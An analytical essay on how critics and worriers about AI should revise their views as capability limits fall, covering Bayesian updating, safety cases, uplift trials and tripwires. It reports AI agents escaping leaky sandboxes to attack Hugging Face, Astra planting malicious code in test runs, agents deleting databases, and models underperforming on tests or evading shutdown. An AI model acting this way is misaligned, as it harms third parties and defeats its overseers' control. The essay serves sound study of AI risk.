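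Suppose a critic is 80% sure that LLMs cannot reason in any serious sense. In 2022 the critic says there is a 10% chance that an AI system will reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 if this view is right, and a 60% chance if it is wrong. The medal comes. The critic's confidence should now be

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.4, or 40%.

A critic who still says 80% is either rejecting the earlier figures or ignoring them. In Tetlock's study, experts who had been wrong typically changed their estimates less than their own earlier figures implied, and those who explained most of the world with one big idea were the most reluctant to change them. The calculation also guards against overreaction, since 40% is far from zero.

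Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, was more tolerant of people who rescue their theories. He thought scientists could reasonably protect a theory's core ideas by changing the assumptions around them, as long as the changes led to new predictions and some of these came true. For example, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where the planet should be and found Neptune there in 1846. The same approach failed with Mercury, which also strayed from its predicted path. Some astronomers supposed that another planet, Vulcan, was close to the Sun, but nobody could find it, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

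Astronomers could test both proposals because each specified where to look. Many attempts to defend a capability limit after an apparent counterexample don't offer a comparable test. For example, someone who says "It solved the puzzle, but that wasn't real reasoning" has predicted nothing until they add what a system without real reasoning will fail at next.

When judging a revised argument, it helps to ask whether the person had stated the new premise before the old one failed, whether their estimate of the risk changed, and what evidence would now count against their view.

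Someone who already had another reason for confidence before the limit fell did not invent it as an excuse, but they may still have to change their estimate. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will gain some dangerous ability and a 10% chance that people will fail to control it if it does. Together these give a risk of 1%. Once AI has the ability, the risk is 10%, even though the critic's view about control hasn't changed. The estimate could stay the same only if the limit had never contributed to the critic's confidence.

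### Hofstadter on chess and GPT-3

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has publicly revised his views at least twice. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

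The blogger oliviahelens recalls in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that David Levy, a chess master, wagered in 1968 that he would not lose to a computer during the next decade, and he was right. Before Kasparov played Deep Blue in 1996, Levy predicted a 6–0 win for Kasparov and said he would stake his life on it. Kasparov won that match 4–2 but lost the rematch a year later. Sceptics then called chess "just brute force" and asked for Go or language instead, which the blogger considers moving the goalposts.

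That is fair to anyone who had treated chess as the test of intelligence and then dropped it. But Hofstadter had also learned that winning at chess was weaker evidence of general ability than he had supposed, because Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. If he was right that chess does not require thought, other chess programs should also have been unable to do anything else, and for many years they were.

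His views on language models changed much more abruptly. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that he and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter called its answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea. The test was less conclusive than it looked, because other users had found that GPT-3 could often pick out nonsense if the prompt allowed it to.

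A year later, in an interview published in the summer of 2023, Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he feared AI would soon eclipse humanity. He had not expected anything like thinking to come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction.

Hofstadter said which belief had failed and did not pretend to have foreseen it, which few people do. His alarm is harder to assess because he gave no probability and was partly mourning the special place of the human mind, which people could lose without coming to any physical harm. The argument that AI will soon eclipse us because it can think leaves as much unexplained as the argument that it is harmless because it cannot. Someone can fear AI and still find its prose hollow, and Hofstadter kept some of his old criticism. That July, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that an essay GPT-4 had produced in his voice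 was nothing like his own writing or thinking.

### LeCun and the leaky sandboxes

Yann LeCun was much calmer about the incidents of summer 2026. In an interview that *Fortune* published on 1 October, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said of the incidents. The agents were supposed to be in sandboxes, sealed-off environments for running untrusted software. He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable".

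Two years earlier, LeCun had emphasised what LLMs lacked, saying that they merely show that one can manipulate language without being intelligent, according to News 24's *Yann LeCun de Meta déclare que les inquiétudes concernant la menace existentielle*. But he had also been making a version of the engineering argument for years, so he did not first turn to it when LLMs became too capable to dismiss.

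In September 2019 Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They said evolution gave some animals that drive, but a machine has no reason to have it unless someone builds it in. When Stuart Russell brought up his coffee robot in the online debate that followed, LeCun shifted from the motives of machines to the competence of engineers. He replied that the example mattered only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them foolish goals with no safeguards. Fortune (2023) reported that in June 2023 he compared human-level AI to the turbojet. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because it hadn't been invented yet, but engineers eventually made turbojets extremely reliable.

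So LeCun already held his premise about control before the event, but the event is evidence against it. In 2019 he found it absurd that the builders of very powerful AI would neglect the safeguards. He now says that OpenAI's safeguards were horribly designed and that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. OpenAI's agents were not superintelligent, unlike the AI in his fantasy world, but there was still the carelessness he had thought so implausible.

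His estimate of the risk was close to zero when he relied on LLMs' lack of planning and reasoning, and it does not seem to have changed now that he grants they are very good at mathematics and code. That is consistent only if he was already almost certain that people would keep control, which is hard to reconcile with his opinion of the labs' security. He has good reason to call the attack on Hugging Face preventable, but most industrial accidents were also preventable and still happened.

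He is wrong that the agents did exactly what they were asked, since OpenAI had told them to use one specified flaw and nothing else. He is closer to the truth if he means that they were pursuing the goal of passing the test. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, start from the same observation and find it worrying. They describe an agent that hit a snag in a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups, and another that got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Samuel had insisted in 1960 that a machine is not a genie, but both agents completed the task as stated, like the genies in old stories.

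Hinton agrees with LeCun about the premise as well. Ma (2026) quotes him in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* as saying that AI systems' main concern at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". He fears that they may derive subgoals that make them want to get rid of people, even if nobody intends it. The two men disagree about whether engineers will foresee and block such subgoals, which OpenAI's engineers did not do in July.

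LeCun also still cites limits on what AI can do. Fortune (2026) reported that he said at Davos in January 2026 that LLMs would never achieve humanlike intelligence. That spring he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). TVN24's Polish account of the interview, *"Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja*, adds that he considered AI tools powerful but still not very good at reasoning. In Seoul on 12 October, according to the Korean news site iNews24, he said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, except in mathematics and software development, it only repeats knowledge people have already accumulated.

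The agents attacked Hugging Face entirely through software, so a limit that doesn't apply to software offers no protection against another such attack. It might still protect people from a takeover that requires robots and factories.

LeCun also told his audience in Seoul that AI development is safer than building jets, provided there are proper safety standards. The comparison is a good one, but it also gives a reason for concern, because jet travel became safe through crashes, public investigations and government certification. In 2023 he rejected regulation that would stall AI development and keep research "under lock and key". He might accept government certification of products, which doesn't require locking up research. But it is strange to have zero concerns about a technology that needs the kind of oversight aircraft get.

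"Totally preventable" is also hard to refute, because after any escape somebody can find the hole and call the sandbox badly designed. LeCun could make the claim testable by describing in advance a sandbox he thinks would hold such agents. If agents then escaped from one built to that description, he would have been wrong about what it takes to contain them, not just about one company's engineers.

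Much of the *Fortune* interview is about the state of mind of LeCun's opponents. He accuses effective altruists (members of a movement that prioritizes reducing existential risk) of "paranoia" and calls Amodei "completely deluded". In 2025 he had already called Amodei deluded about the "dangers and power" of AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. Even if he is right about his opponents, that isn't evidence that agents will stay in their sandboxes. His account of the executives' motives is also not very consistent. In the spring interview he told people not to listen to them because they have an interest in stressing how powerful their products are. In October he called their talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If the warnings are that bad for business, a wish to sell more AI is a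 poor explanation for them.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further than most sceptics in saying beforehand what would test their view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they said they expected AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and to remain a tool people can control. They gave no probabilities, but they tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology.

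"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The reason it gives is that such tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance limits how well anyone can do, and that people are already near the limit. It accepts that machines are far better than people at chess, where it says speed matters more.

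The version of *AI is Not Normal Technology* on the forum LessWrong calls both predictions baseless and says that events are already falsifying them. As evidence on forecasting, it said that LLMs had overtaken the median member of the public and were on course to match superforecasters by mid-2027. The Forecasting Research Institute reported probable parity sooner, in July 2026. But the prediction still stands as worded, because parity is not outperformance and the institute's test did not pit AI against teams of people with tools. The prediction has no deadline and does not quantify "meaningfully", so its defenders could keep saying for a long time that it still holds.

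How far AI could surpass the best human forecasters may depend on the subject. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a predictable game. An AI that predicted such games only slightly better than people might already be close to the best possible score. If elections are similar, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about them, but the limit would come from the unpredictability of elections rather than from something AI lacks. It would apply equally to people trying to defend themselves.

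An AI that only matched the best people could still change a great deal. In *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, Dan Gardner imagines having hundreds of elite forecasters on call at all hours, and he thinks everyone with an internet connection soon will. A hostile government or a fraudster would have them too, so the prediction about forecasting could come true and still give little reassurance.

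On persuasion, the LessWrong version cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive in debates than people were. It also mentions several people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Changing someone's opinion in a debate is different from getting them to act against their own interests. The suicides are closer to that, but they don't show that AI is better at it than a person is.

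A stronger test came in June 2026. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Whether this refutes the prediction depends on what self-interest means. Donors end up poorer, but most presumably want to help the charity, and Narayanan and Kapoor were probably thinking of something more like fraud. The result is much stronger evidence against their reason for the prediction, which was that trained people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. If that were true, AI should not have beaten professionals by a factor of almost three. To defend the prediction, they would need a new reason to think that deceiving people is different from raising money.

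In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan admitted in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underplayed jaggedness, AI's tendency to be excellent at some things and poor at others, and so had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas like cybersecurity.

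Narayanan and Kapoor's admission about testing concerns a central part of their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they had written that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. They conceded the point, though they could have defended the claim by calling the test a kind of deployment.

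The same guide contains another sign of good faith. A month after the disappointing release of GPT-5, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers who had moved towards their view because of the model that they might have misunderstood the view, which does not depend on AI's abilities improving slowly. Tetlock's experts mostly made excuses only when their predictions failed, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor turned down evidence that seemed to favour them. Since they did not count a weak model as support for their view, they can fairly discount some of the evidence against it from a strong one.

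Their policy views have also changed. In 2025 they argued that staying in control would require no "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". Now they see an urgent need for technical and policy measures, want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and say that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in it. They can reasonably reply that liability is hardly drastic, and that they emphasised control over alignment (training a system to behave well) from the start. But they now make staying in control conditional on that investment, which is a real change.

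They also claim success for their prediction that AI's effects would develop without sudden jumps. They note that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. But this evidence covers only the misbehaviour that people found, so it would leave out any agents that hid their tracks well. OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were still doing inside its own systems, so we can't be confident that nothing else escaped attention.

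In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor called their central idea "a very weak claim" and noted that many readers find it almost tautological. The idea is that a long chain of events separates an increase in AI's abilities from its effects on society, and that people can intervene along the way. Few people who worry about AI would deny this. Lakatos would allow a core idea that is this hard to refute, but the framework then has to be judged by the predictions around it. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a new one, saying that their framework will be tested by whether public anger changes how AI companies behave. The test would be better if they set a date and listed the changes that would count.

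### Barnett's challenge to the worriers

People who warn about AI also make predictions that fail. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 looks like* in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical forecasts "eerily accurate" but say it got AI's effects on society wrong overall, which Kokotajlo conceded in a discussion with one of them. They also point out that many people expected AI to be used for large-scale election manipulation, which had not happened as of September 2025.

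Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made a broader complaint in an October 2023 LessWrong essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky had long argued that people would find it extremely hard to tell a machine what they value. In a 2007 story, he imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Someone wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and the device blows up the building and hurls her out. To rule out every such result, one would have to spell out nearly everything people care about.

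Barnett argued that by 2023 GPT-4 could judge such outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. It could judge that the mother should be alive at the end, though nobody had written that rule. In his view, if writing down human values had been a large part of the problem, that part had turned out to be easier than expected, and people who had predicted disaster should have become somewhat more hopeful. He did not claim that GPT-4 would act on these judgments.

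Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had never expected a clever AI to misunderstand people. They thought the hard part was making it care. Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* supports their account. Barnett answered that he had not accused them of predicting that AI would misunderstand people. He said they should have been surprised that, before anyone had built a superintelligence, people had a model of human values that they could question and use to train or check other systems. A further objection is that such a model might work in ordinary cases but fail when a much more capable system searches for outcomes that the model wrongly approves of.

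Suppose someone worried about AI gave a 30% chance that people would manage to specify their values, and a 20% chance that they could then make a superintelligent AI act on them. The chance of a good outcome would be 6%. If GPT-4 raised the first figure to 90%, the chance of a good outcome should have risen to 18%. This person would still expect disaster, but less confidently. Someone who had given 90% for the first figure from the start would have no reason to change their estimate. Yudkowsky and his allies did not publish separate figures like these, so nobody can work out how much they should have changed theirs.

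The incidents of 2026 support the idea that a system can know what people want without caring about it. Some of OpenAI's agents knowingly went beyond their task, much as Bensinger's title would lead one to expect. Lakatos would count that in the worriers' favour. But these models were in a hacking test with their filters off, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often a system in ordinary use will ignore what it knows people want.

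People who worry about AI have a weaker case when they discount good behaviour. Some of them argue that an AI with dangerous goals would behave well until it was strong enough to win, so its good conduct is no evidence of safety. This may be true of a system that can plan such a deception and is confident that it is being watched, but it can't be true of every system. If bad behaviour in a test raises the estimate of danger, then good behaviour in a test where bad behaviour could have appeared has to lower it at least slightly. Anyone who cites the AISI runs in which agents overstepped should also give some weight to the many more in which they did not.

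## What would a well-supported argument from a capability limit look like?

An AI system's failure to do something dangerous in a test is evidence of safety, and developers also rely on such failures when they decide whether to release a model. In an inability argument, a developer documents why a system is safe, based on tests showing that it cannot do the harmful thing. This argument needs the same three premises as a critic's argument that AI is not dangerous because of a capability limit, but the developer has to write down and defend the steps that critics usually leave out.

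### How an inability argument works

A well-supported argument would take the form of a safety case, which comes from engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers are supposed to maintain them from the start of development until the system is decommissioned.

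*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to AI and used the example of a robber and a diamond to explain four kinds of safety argument. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security service vouches for its safety (deference). An infant could not steal the diamond even if nobody guarded it, and an inability argument for an AI system likewise has to hold with every filter and restriction removed.

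Later that year, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out a detailed version for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They first define a harm by its attacker, method and target. In their main example, a person with no technical expertise uses a model to find and exploit flaws in a country's critical infrastructure. They recommend testing the easiest attacks first, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

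The developer then lists the abilities the attack needs, in this case finding a flaw and exploiting it. Nobody can safely test these on a real power station, so the developer chooses proxy tasks, harmless exercises that need similar skills. Goemans and colleagues suggest hacking puzzles where the model must retrieve a hidden string, like those in the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July 2026. The pass mark is based on human performance, such as a cybersecurity apprentice's score. If a non-expert using the model still scores lower, the developer can argue that the model doesn't turn amateurs into apprentices.

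The next step is elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. Testers give the model tools, try many prompts and train it on worked examples of the task until further effort brings little improvement. Even then they won't find every trick that users will discover after release, so the developer also needs a safety margin. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this margin with easier versions of the task. A model that cannot find a simple flaw even when told which file it is in is further from being able to attack a power station than one that fails only at the last step.

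A wide margin protects against better use of the same model, but not against the next model. GPT-4's near-total failure on PlanBench's renamed problems looked like a very wide margin until o1-preview solved more than half of them. An inability argument therefore needs a date for retesting and a plan for what to do if the result changes. Goemans and colleagues ask for a procedure to revise the argument and another to take the model offline quickly. A developer cannot take a model offline once people have downloaded it, so an argument for releasing one has to cover a longer period.

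They also list ways the argument could fail, which they call defeaters. Because the developer wants to sell its model, it may choose tasks that the model does badly. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of harms may be incomplete. And a developer that finds a new danger after release has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw the model.

Unlike most critics who cite a limit, the people who developed the inability argument expected it to stop working as AI became more capable. Clymer and colleagues rated it strong for the systems of early 2024 but weak for very capable ones, because a system that could do half of a country's mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) also predict that the argument will stop working. An inability argument therefore includes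 a commitment to check whether the limit still holds, instead of assuming that it will last.

### When developers could no longer show the limit

Anthropic reached that point with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had argued that its earlier models could not significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it announced stricter safeguards for Opus 4, it said it could no longer clearly rule this out, although it had not established that the model could give such help. In a small trial that Anthropic described in the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), people wrote plans for acquiring a bioweapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The new safeguards were filters against requests for help with such weapons and tighter security to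 stop anyone stealing the model.

OpenAI made similar decisions. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive proof, and in February 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in hacking, according to that model's system card. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

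When a company says it can't rule out a danger, we usually learn little about the size of the risk. We learn more here because the same companies could rule the danger out for earlier models, and tests can detect that change. Acting on the change also saves time, since a company that waited for proof would be using or selling the model in the meantime. With Astra, OpenAI moved from doubt to its highest danger level in 25 days.

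OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. It could no longer justify the release by saying that the model was too weak to do harm, so it relied on control instead. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities. AISI tested an earlier version with the filters off, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model planted malicious code in software that other people depend on, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were off limits. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. These results make the filters very important, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that nobody yet had well-established methods for proving that such controls work.

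Developers still make some inability arguments. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The inability argument there applies to a narrower and more difficult harm. Critics who still say that AI is harmless because it can't hack are claiming a limit that Anthropic no longer claims, even though it has the most to gain from doing so.

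### A limit that held in the laboratory

Written plans are a poor substitute for laboratory work, which depends on steady hands, clean technique and knowing what a healthy cell culture looks like. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

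The tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. Nobody taught them how or told them which materials to order. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

This is much better evidence for a limit than a critic's failed chatbot prompt, because the team registered its plan in advance and measured the ability the harm would require. But so few people finished that the result is very imprecise. The completion rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

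Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. More of the LLM group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), on average about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the LLM group had completed 21 of them. Their combined estimate, calculated after seeing the data, was that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and ingredients, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

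The five people who finished without any AI show that some novices can do this work with the internet alone, so the trial doesn't prove that amateurs are incapable of it. It supports the narrower claim that the models of mid-2025 did not help many more of them succeed. That finding was useful, and it also shows that proxy tasks can exaggerate a danger, since LLMs were already beating experts on written biology tests. But nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026, so an inability argument that relies on this one is overdue for retesting.

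### How much a failed test proves

Success in a fair test shows that a system has an ability, but a system can fail for reasons other than lacking the ability. The testers may not have elicited its best performance, or it may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out some attack. If the model can, a hurried test has a 30% chance of missing it, and if it can't, it will certainly fail. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is still

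(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.23, or 23%.

With a thorough test that would miss the ability only 5% of the time, the chance that the model has it falls to just under 5%. The model's score is the same in both cases, so a critic who reports only that a model failed leaves out the most important number, which is how often the test misses the ability. Nobody knows this rate exactly, but testers can estimate it by checking how often later users get a model to do something it failed to do in the original test.

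### Etzioni's canaries

Sceptics outside the companies have occasionally said in advance what observations would end their confidence. Such an observation is a tripwire if it also calls for a changed view or action. In February 2020 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, proposed several in *MIT Technology Review*. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned miners of poisonous air. He argued that when one appeared, people would still have "ample time" before human-level AI to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

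*new article from oren etzioni*, a reader's notes posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four canaries: AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. As of October 2026, progress on them varies widely.

Winograd schemas are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. Language models can now do this, and they were already close when Etzioni proposed it as a warning sign. In 2019 researchers at his institute noted that models scored about 90% on the standard set, and built a harder one because they doubted that the models had common sense. Etzioni thought that by the time a machine passed the full Turing test, it would be too late for a warning. In a 2025 experiment, people who chatted with GPT-4.5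 and a human for five minutes picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character. That test is easier than the one he probably had in mind, but hardly anyone concluded that human-level AI had arrived.

Self-driving cars have only partly arrived, since driverless taxis still work only in some cities. AI has not replaced human doctors, although software does very well at parts of the job. In 2025 Microsoft reported that its system correctly diagnosed about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors working without books or colleagues.

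The canary about learning problems is the hardest to grade. In 2020 people decided what a system should learn, from which data and how to score it. AI now seems closer to doing this itself, but it has not got there yet. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, but its own models produced the ratings. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

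Etzioni deserves credit for naming observations, his "canaries", that could count against him, but the ones he chose worked less well. AI met the language canary long before those for driving and medicine, so waiting for all four would have taken too long, while reacting to the first would have meant acting before ChatGPT existed. The canaries were also meant to warn of human-level AI, but a system can cause harm without being human-level, and none of them would have warned Hugging Face. The time between a warning and the danger may not be ample, since OpenAI went from its first precautionary High rating for hacking to its first Critical one in about seven months.

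By the time self-driving cars and AI doctors are in wide use, engineers will have had to solve some safety problems, which counts in Etzioni's favour. But those solutions may not work for far more capable systems. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a more systematic way to choose warning signs. Experts map which advances depend on which others, then look for the ones that would open the way to many more. This method would be less likely to produce a list of jobs that people find impressive, but it depends on the experts drawing the map correctly.

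### What sceptics and worriers said would move them

A tripwire can settle an argument only if both sides would change their views when it is triggered. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and 11 who were worried about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, chosen from the institute's earlier persuasion tournament. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the participants read, debated online and met in pairs on video calls. The median time spent was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group.

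Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median worrier put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and several of the worriers who had lowered their estimates attributed the change to governments' reaction to GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the gap.

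A belief in lasting limits on AI doesn't explain it either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly above the worriers' 88%. But the sceptics expected the consequences to arrive much more slowly. Their median date for AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the worriers. They also thought killing everyone would be very hard and that society would respond to early signs of danger.

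The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The table shows each group's median estimates of how likely each finding is and of the risk of existential catastrophe if that finding occurs.

| Finding by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of finding | Sceptics: risk if found | Worriers: chance of finding | Worriers: risk if found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
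| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown in the wild | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

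The finding about copying and evading shutdown was expected to bring the two sides closer than any other, but to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. It would make the median sceptic ten times as worried. The worriers would change their views mainly if it didn't happen, because several more years without such abilities would reassure them a little. The attack on Hugging Face does not meet the question's conditions, because the agents never had to sustain themselves outside a laboratory or evade a determined attempt to shut them down.

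The median member of either group would learn nothing about the risk from several familiar milestones, such as AI systems writing published review articles and top-ten phone apps, or economic growth in the United States averaging 4% a year. That fits the sceptics' view of the future, since they already expect very capable AI and have no reason to panic when it passes another test, though they would react to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Each group would also react strongly if people it trusted changed their minds. That is reasonable if those people have learned something new, but it doesn't help us work out what the new evidence should be.

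The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and they spent only about ten minutes on most of these estimates. On one question, about AI killing people in two increasingly deadly events, the worriers' median estimate of the later risk was 37% in the quick version and 17% in a version that allowed about an hour. A confident sceptic also can't expect to change their estimate much, for a mathematical reason. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to learning something that would raise it to 1%, because a higher chance would by itself put the risk above 0.1%. But a sceptic can still name the unlikely discovery that would raise their estimate, as these sceptics did.

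### Five questions for a new dismissal

A reader who comes across a new argument that AI is safe because it can't do something can ask:

1. Which harm does the argument rule out, and which harms does it leave open?
2. Does the easiest way of causing that harm really need the missing ability?
3. How hard did anyone try to get current systems to do it, and by how much did they fall short?
4. How long is the limit supposed to last, and would a likely change in training or tools remove it?
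5. What observation would show that it has fallen, and would it come early enough to act on?

Steven Pinker's open letter of September 2026 answers the first question well, because he is sceptical only about a takeover. Much of his case is about motives, which these questions don't cover, but he has also pointed to a limit, which is that some knowledge comes only from observation and experiment.

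That limit is real, and no improvement in training will remove it. It can be established without a test, but someone would have to measure how much it would slow an AI system down, which depends on the subject. An agent can try out an attack on a piece of software in seconds, while living cells take days or weeks to grow no matter who runs the experiment, as the novices in the biology trial found. So the limit would hold back an AI system that needed a new pathogen or new kinds of robot far more than one that spread through computer networks, or one that governments had put in charge of their factories, as they do in *AI 2027*.

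A good reason to revisit Pinker's argument would be a laboratory where AI systems choose, run and interpret experiments without people and get reliable results several times faster than human teams. As long as such laboratories are rare, the limit he describes is a good reason to doubt that a machine could go from a clever idea to control of the world in a few weeks. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a takeover that takes ten years, because the system would have time for the experiments. To rule out a slow takeover, Pinker would have to show that people would notice it and stop it.
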